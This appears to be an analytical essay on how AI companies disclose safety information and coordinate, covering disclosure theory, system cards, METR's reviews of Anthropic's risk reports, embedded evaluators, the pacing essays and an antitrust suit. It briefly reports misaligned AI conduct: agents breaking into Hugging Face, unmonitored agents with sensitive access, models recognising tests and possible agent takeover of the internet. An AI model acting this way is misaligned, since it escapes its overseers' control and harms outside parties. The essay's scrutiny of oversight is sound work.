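If every company kept quiet, readers would assume a score of 50, so every company above 50 would do better to publish. The silent companies would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. That would lower the average to 12.5, and so on, until only a company with a score of 0 had no reason to publish.

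Economists use the term "unravelling" for companies disclosing information voluntarily because readers would take silence as a sign of bad news. It requires neither honest companies nor a regulator, only readers who expect a company with good news to publish it. If it worked for AI companies, outsiders could rely on voluntary system cards and treat a missing card as a warning.

### How companies can keep quiet anyway

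Publishing may harm a company, and Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds this harm to the argument as a fixed cost. Suppose publishing harms a company as much as losing 10 points of trust would. A company at the dividing line, t, does equally well by publishing (t − 10) or keeping quiet (t/2), so t is 20. Companies below 20 keep quiet, and readers treat them all as a 10. If the harm equals 50 points or more, no company publishes.

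Publishing details of a dangerous ability might help attackers, and publishing details of training might help an AI company's rivals. But outsiders cannot measure these harms, so a company can also cite them as a reason to withhold an embarrassing result.

Readers may also not know whether a company has a result at all. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company ran no test, and that it has no way to prove this. The silent companies now include untested ones, which average 50, and tested ones with scores below some cut-off t, which average t/2. A company exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing, so t must equal the average for the whole silent group:

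t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

The threshold for publishing a score is 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41. Out of 1,000 companies, 500 have no result, about 293 publish their score, and about 207 hide a score below 41. A company that hides a score of 10 gets the same trust as one that never ran the test.

If 90% of companies run the test, the cut-off falls to about 24. Silence also becomes more suspicious, because 68% of the silent companies are hiding a result, compared with 29% before. A believable promise to run a test is therefore useful even if the company doesn't promise to publish the result. A fixed timetable, like the one for Anthropic's risk reports, helps in the same way, because it leaves the company few innocent explanations for a missing report.

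Companies decide what to test, whereas Dye treats testing as a matter of chance. A company that expects a score below 41 would hide the result anyway, so it can save money by skipping the test.

Readers may be too trusting when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player see a number from 1 to 5 and either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player guessed the number and earned more for being accurate, while the first earned more for a higher guess. In theory, only a player with a 1 has no reason to reveal it. Players revealed high numbers but often hid low ones, and many guessers were not sceptical enough when a number was hidden.

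Slightly generous guesses are enough to stop the unravelling. If players hide every 1 and 2, the right guess after silence is 1.5. If the guesser says 2 instead, a player with a 2 gains nothing by revealing it. The players who hid their numbers expected generous guesses, and on average they were right. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been. Readers of system cards seldom get such feedback, since a test result a company hides usually stays hidden.

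### What outsiders can check in a system card

Unravelling also requires that readers can verify whatever a company publishes, but they can verify only some of the claims in a system card.

| Claim | Whether an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| The model gets a certain score on a public benchmark | Mostly, by running the benchmark on the released model |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Partly, by making such requests, though the company may close the account |
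| The model lacks a dangerous skill even with its safeguards off | Only if the company provides that version |
| The model behaved well while the company was using it internally | Only with the company's records |

The company also chooses which tests to report. If it runs ten and describes only the six that went well, every sentence in the card may be true. Readers who know it ran ten will suspect the other four went badly, but the rest will see a clean record. This is Dye's problem again, and a company could reduce it by publishing its list of tests before it runs them.

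Cards often include a section by outside testers, but those testers may depend heavily on the company. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's model could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can treat its section as a second opinion on Anthropic's data rather than separate measurements.

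Even an accurate system card may cover the wrong period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also do harm inside the company long before the card is written.

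### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, Google had already tested the model for safety, and a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained almost nothing about dangerous abilities. A fuller account later reported that the model had reached none of the critical levels in Google's safety framework, but had set off an early warning for cyberattacks.

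Google said it had done the tests, so readers had no need to wonder whether results existed. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, they should have suspected bad news when the results were delayed, and the early warning was mildly bad news. But a slow approval process would have caused the same delay. Calling the release "experimental" is harder to defend, because millions of people could use the model and the label did not change the risk to them.

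In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". Johannes Heidecke, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later added that it was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a card. This is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, since a weaker model of the same kind is unlikely to have a dangerous ability that the stronger one lacks. It is a poorer argument about behaviour, because behaviour can get worse from one model to the next. Within days of the release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than the older GPT-4o after further training on insecure code. OpenAI did include GPT-4.1 when it opened a web page of safety results in May.

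OpenAI decided for itself which models counted as frontier models. When it released a model without a card, readers could not tell whether the model was too weak to need one or had results the company would rather not discuss. A company can remove this doubt by defining in advance which releases need a card, and some laws now set that definition.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly. Its December 2025 edition rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they built their main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Companies could submit their own answers, and the researchers looked for public information about those that didn't. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

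Part of the fall in scores reflects new questions and newly included companies, but Meta had scored 60 the year before. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the effects of their models in use. A company gets a point for disclosing information, whether favourable or not, and many of the questions have little to do with catastrophic risk. So a low score is not evidence that a company is hiding a dangerous ability. It does suggest that readers have not been penalising companies for failing to disclose, since most companies leave most of the questions unanswered.

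### Risk reports and METR's reviews

A risk report makes an argument, so an outsider has to judge the reasoning as well as the facts. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misaligned models rests on eight main claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The section also lists ways it could be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

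The report contains bad news that Anthropic could probably have withheld. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and retroactively gave a worse rating to a category of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights several disclosures, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

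These disclosures are evidence that Anthropic reports at least some of its failures. But neither of the two ratings that got worse rose above "low", so the report is weaker evidence of what the company would publish if an honest rating were "high".

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The claim was probably right, but the report gave readers little reason to believe it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

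In October METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from the internal version and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made small changes but kept all its conclusions.

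The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which will stop being true as the models improve. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In Nozick's terms, they thought the statement was probably true but doubted that Anthropic would have said something else if it had been false.

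The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for removing them, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. The public version still gave readers too favourable an impression, and they would not have known this without the review.

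METR had much more access for its next piece of work, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might plausibly have already crossed the Risk Report's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Verrecchia described this kind of reason for withholding information, and it is a serious one if faster progress elsewhere would itself be dangerous. METR published a table of the important evidence it could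 and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. But they cannot interpret that evidence themselves, and METR says much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

### Embedded evaluators

METR's deeper access followed a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said the company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators were to have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and to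 publish without its editorial control.

The work began within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access and that the company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic.

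*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' findings, while EconoTimes notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive ones. Both can be true. For its November assessment, METR could publish its verdict and say that Anthropic had made redactions, but it could not publish much of the evidence.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views and tell good evaluators from those that are just friendly to the companies. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement instead of the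 company's.

Readers need to know who pays the evaluators. Anthropic says that independence is partly financial and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR did its work on Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It therefore has less to lose financially by displeasing Anthropic than an evaluator that depends on fees from AI companies.

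In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

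METR's published criticisms partly answer the worry about friendship between evaluators and the company. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's report far from adequate. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict every time, so nobody has yet seen it tell the company that a model is too dangerous to keep using. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss the people who supervise it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which would deal with this objection if the law also stopped companies from dismissing them.

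OpenAI has started a narrower programme. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, soon after Amodei did. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

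Those limits are considerable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about OpenAI might well keep quiet.

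OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He adds that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord from September and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI could be starting to retreat to an easier standard, or the programme could be a first step towards meeting the pledge. Setting a date for wider access would help outsiders judge which is happening.

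Google and Meta have done less of this in public, although both took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a month-long pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies could start operating outside human control. METR found that redactions removed no important evidence, except where noted in the report.

In December the White House announced firmer dates for the companies that had signed its accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company can therefore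 meet the audit pledge by signing a contract. If no audit has appeared a year later, outsiders will not know whether the auditor is still working or has found something the company would rather not publish.

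## Statements meant to coordinate companies, staff and governments

The companies that agreed at the White House to hire auditors all made the same promise, so each could expect its rivals to bear a similar burden. That expectation may matter more than what outsiders learn from the pledge about any one company. A coordination signal can lead others to match a course of action even if they learn nothing from it about how safe a model is.

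### When an announcement can help

Suppose two companies each decide whether to restrain the development of their strongest models or race. Each cell below gives the first company's payoff, then its rival's, using invented figures.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but a company that restrains alone gets nothing. If the company thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, it can expect:

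restraint: 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

A company does better by holding back only if p, the probability that the other company will also hold back, is above two-thirds. Two companies that would both rather hold back will therefore race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back.

The economist Joseph Farrell argued in *Communication, Coordination and Nash Equilibrium* (1988) that an announcement can help in games like this. If a company announces restraint and its rival believes it, the rival will show restraint too. The company then does best by keeping its word, because that gives it a payoff of 4 rather than 3. This makes the announcement self-committing, and the rival can work that out.

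Robert Aumann replied in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a company planning to race would make the same announcement, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival believes it and restrains. A company wants its rival to restrain whether or not it plans to do so itself. The announcement is therefore not self-signaling, so a sceptical rival should still think restraint only 60% likely.

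Which side is right depends partly on when the company decides what to do. Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that announcements helped subjects cooperate, but less so when senders had chosen their action before writing the message. A company that promises restraint after ordering the chips for its next model is in the same position as the senders who chose first.

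Talk alone cannot help if a company gets 5, not 3, by racing while its rival restrains. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, racing is worth 2 + 3p and restraint is worth 4p, so racing is always worth more. Even a company that trusted its rival completely would race, and the rival knows this.

A penalty could make promises useful again. If each company loses 1.5 by racing after promising restraint, racing against a restrained rival is worth 3.5, and restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to show restraint. With a penalty above 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

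Monitoring can have a similar effect. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, and a company that restrains finds out after four months that its rival is racing, then starts racing too. The rival gets the higher rate for only a third of the year and ends up with 3, less than the 4 it would have got from restraint. Restraint is then the better choice if each company thinks the other is more than 40% likely to restrain. If a company takes longer than eight months to find out, racing is the better choice again.

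It is hard to tell which figures are closer to the truth. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to mistrust, since no company could be confident that the others would follow. Mistrust is the problem in the first game, but companies in the second game would have ignored the letter too.

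Some companies may not prefer joint restraint to a joint race. A company in third place might expect a pause to keep it there. Karnofsky expects some rivals to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so he doubts that the industry is in the second game, usually called a prisoner's dilemma.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a company can improve its rivals' conduct without negotiating with them, through what he calls a "race to the top". A company shows that a careful practice is affordable, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other companies to adopt it. The company also publishes its safety techniques for others to use. Amodei stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

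Amodei's most specific evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. When these candidates accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done this, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

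This would change the payoffs in the second game. If a company that raced alone lost researchers, and losing them lowered its payoff by more than 1, it would do better to match its rival's restraint.

But the rivals are relying on what recruits say about their own motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates cite X to fit in at Anthropic, which gives other companies a false idea of how much X matters. Amodei makes his request after the candidate has accepted, so the candidate no longer needs to impress an interviewer. But the request comes from their new chief executive, and a recruit who came for the pay would probably find it easy to comply. Records of which offers candidates refused, before and after a rival adopted X, would be better evidence.

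Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company does more to raise other companies' standards if it is in the lead, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. In his view, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence and gets only modest precautions in return. Someone who thinks those precautions are sufficient, as Amodei broadly does, can reasonably accept the same tradeoff.

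### How frameworks spread

Safety frameworks look like the strategy's biggest success. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, and California now requires large developers to publish theirs. Karnofsky says that requiring companies to have such a framework is a substantial part of the most promising AI legislation. In his experience, policymakers are much more willing to require what companies already do than something nobody has tried.

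But rivals might have adopted frameworks without Anthropic's example. Karnofsky and METR were pitching the idea to the industry in 2023, so two companies could have taken it from the same source. Governments also set deadlines. Google DeepMind published its first framework days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline for companies that had signed the Seoul pledge. Anthropic may have made the pledge easier to sign by showing that a framework was possible, but the dates fit pressure from governments at least as well as pressure from recruits.

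Better evidence would come from a practice that one company started and no government or common adviser had requested. Giving outside evaluators access to models is a fair example. Altman promised this within hours of Amodei doing so, in almost the same words, which is hard to explain except as a response. OpenAI then provided narrower access, so Amodei's example affected OpenAI's announcement more than its practice.

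Basing laws on company policy can also work against safety. If legislators mostly require what companies already do, a company can limit future regulation by doing little now, or by citing its own framework as proof that stricter rules are unnecessary.

### Clauses tied to competitors' conduct

Several frameworks depend openly on what rivals do. Anthropic's escape clauses are the best known, but other companies have their own.

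OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

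Google DeepMind took a looser approach in February 2025. It wrote that some measures do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. It added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar, but it set no test for deciding whether they had.

Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model's risk classification can depend on what competitors have released. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta lists, so the same model might no longer reach it once a rival has released an equally dangerous one.

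A sensible argument for such clauses is that a company prevents little harm by withholding dangerous help that criminals can already get from another company's model. But the clauses can also lead companies to keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose two companies each have safeguards worth 10, and each may drop to its rival's level. Each also underrates the other's safeguards by 1 because it can't see everything the other does. One company thinks its rival is at 9 and drops to 9. The rival thinks that company is now at 8 and drops to 8, and so on, although neither meant to be the less careful.

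OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay stronger than the weaker developer's should prevent that spiral. It protects less against a third company that is simply careless. If that company's safeguards are worth 3, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3 unless it judged that the reduction would add meaningfully to the risk, and OpenAI alone makes that judgement.

A clause supports matching upwards only if it requires the company to do more when its rivals do more. Anthropic's promise to delay its most capable models until it matches careful rivals is one such clause. Anthropic made a broader offer in a 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors. Felstead quotes the company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

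That sentence is a prediction about Anthropic's conduct, not a promise. Still, it suits the first game, where a company wants to restrain itself if and only if its rival does. But two companies can both sincerely make this offer and keep racing, each waiting for the other to stop. Anthropic recognised that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but its offer left all three open.

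### Coordinating a company's own staff

A company's departments can face the same problem as rival companies. Each may be willing to work on a safeguard if the others do, but see little point in it otherwise.

Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's defence against people who try to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. By his account, researchers prioritised building classifiers largely because the policy had created pressure to do so. Other teams had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, update them, respond to customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should be exempt. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers.

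One gap can make this kind of defence fail, because attackers will look for it. If six teams each have an independent 80% chance of doing their part, the chance that all six will is about 26%. At 95% each, it is about 74%. A small increase in each team's reliability therefore makes it much more likely that every team will do its part.

Karnofsky credits the policy with producing that kind of increase. Busy people who disagreed about the danger could all see that the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it, took part in decisions across the company that might affect the policy. Anthropic had also published a report on its safeguards, and staff who wanted to weaken something would remark that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

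The document coordinated employees less well where its meaning was unclear. Some thought the policy's security standard required Anthropic to stop even its own skilled engineers from stealing a model. Others thought it covered only outsiders and less sophisticated insiders. The next set of requirements, which Karnofsky found daunting and abstract, produced little of the earlier urgency.

This is the testimony of one insider with a financial stake in the company, and he isn't sure the filters deserved all the effort that went into them. Still, it is a plausible account of how a voluntary document can change behaviour. Unlike rival companies, departments share an employer that can reward and punish them, so a chief executive's announcement to staff is much less like cheap talk than the same announcement to a competitor.

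### The pacing essays

The largest attempt at coordination between companies began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they had, but he did not propose halting training.

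*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that endorsements followed the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed ninety minutes later that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

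The four men undertook very different things.

| Speaker | What he undertook alone | What he asked of others or left to them |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies; government help with the legal obstacles; an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states |
| Altman | Outside evaluators inside OpenAI; no share listing in 2026 | A federal framework with consistent safety requirements |
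| Musk | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis | Nothing | Agreement on the details |

Nobody in the table promised to slow down alone. Amodei treated the pace as a matter for joint action, which fits his argument, since anyone who holds back alone loses in both versions of the game. His evaluators could help by providing monitoring that makes restraint safer for everyone. He also set a limit on any slowdown, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies gave up more than their lead over China.

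Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but, as Berkowitz notes, had since stayed out of industry-wide calls for a slowdown. His endorsement is therefore slightly better evidence than one from someone who often makes such statements. Aumann's objection still fully applies, however, because Musk's company gains if Anthropic slows down, whether or not Musk's company also does.

Altman gave up more when he said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company. Delaying a listing is a real sacrifice if OpenAI was otherwise ready to sell its shares, but outsiders don't know whether it was. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) contrasts Altman with Amodei, who was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's own listing. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf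 adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that keeps the companies in the same order benefits the leader most.

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their favour. This is a poor test, because a company that sincerely wanted joint restraint would still race if it expected its rivals to, so its failure to slow down alone is only weak evidence of insincerity. If one sincere company in ten would slow down alone and no insincere company would, not doing so multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by 0.9 (the likelihood ratio). Slowing down alone would be very strong evidence of sincerity.

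The terms of the regulation a company requests are more revealing. In November, Amodei published a second essay outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wrote that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that companies should remain liable for careless harm even if they comply with the law. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. Even with Amodei's terms, a company could gain from rules that smaller rivals found expensive.

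The American government has taken up parts of the plan. Amodei notes that the White House accord recommended that companies across the industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the White House also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can help each country learn of incidents in the other, but it gives neither much reason to expect the other to show restraint.

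### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They treat the public statements of 12 September as the main part of the alleged agreement. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked the government to support a global effort.

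The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to rivals replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut".

The Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause by AI companies would be such an agreement. Safety concerns may not excuse it. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

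None of the companies had commented when the Associated Press reported the suit. Their most natural defence is that there was no agreement, because Amodei published a proposal, three people praised it, and every company remained free to do as it liked. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that firms merely watching and matching one another's conduct is "not in itself unlawful". OpenAI could add that it had its own reasons. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside the company for weeks.

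The defence is strong, but it is awkward for companies that want rivals to rely on their words. The less the executives promised on 12 September, the safer they are in court, and the less reason each has to expect the others to slow down. Felstead identifies the same conflict in any future pause. Commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and consequences for cheating would all make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made a deal.

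Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a slowdown agreed for safety needs special protection or existing law can already recognise genuine cooperation.

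Officials have been suspicious of the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' bid, which by then was for a broad exemption, "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The breadth matters because a company that wanted cover for a cartel would have little use for permission to discuss safety tests but would value general permission to agree on the pace of development.

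Felstead describes an arrangement that might reduce the legal risk, based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test its models and tell it to pause if one proved dangerous. The auditor would then notify the other companies, and they would pause work on similar models. The companies would make no direct promises to each other, but each could expect the others to pause. A court might still treat the contracts as one agreement, because one company's failed test would hold back its competitors' products. If Congress required the pauses, the companies would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal. In June, however, Felstead thought this was the least likely solution in the near term.

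## Statements that show which group the speaker belongs to

When Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about Amodei's essay on pacing, he gave no reasons and made no commitment, so readers mainly learned whose side he was on. A statement that mainly does this is a group marker. It amounts to "I am one of you", whereas a coordination signal amounts to "I will do X if you do". An executive who sends a coordination signal lets people down by not doing X. Even without a promise to break, someone who uses a group marker can let people down by siding with the group's opponents.

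A statement that shows which group the speaker belongs to can be sincere and true. People who think AI is dangerous usually say so, and others who agree recognise them by it.

### Protecting one's place in a group

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) describe "identity-protective cognition", a tendency to fit evidence to the view that prevails in one's own group. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change does no noticeable harm to the climate, but she may lose her friends' trust if she disagrees with them about it. It can therefore be in her interest to misread the evidence, although everyone suffers if everyone does the same. Few factual questions become signs of group loyalty in this way.

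Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number. Other subjects saw the same numbers as counts of cities where crime fell or rose, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the subjects, so the correct answer favoured the ban in only some cases.

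People's politics made no real difference to their answers about skin cream. On guns, they were more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics. This gap was about 25 percentage points among people who were weak with numbers and 45 among those who were good with them, which suggests that able people use their skill to defend their side.

The finding about people who are good with numbers has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People who were better with numbers gave more correct answers whether or not the answer suited them. The paper also lists one successful replication by another team, six failures and three mixed results. But Stagnaro and colleagues still found the basic bias in their own data, where people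 were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics.

This research suggests that most readers, including critics of the companies, will judge statements from their own side somewhat too leniently. It gives no good reason to think that clever AI researchers are especially prone to tribal thinking. The theory fits company leaders less well than it fits the public, because a leader's mistaken beliefs could make AI more dangerous.

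### What membership costs

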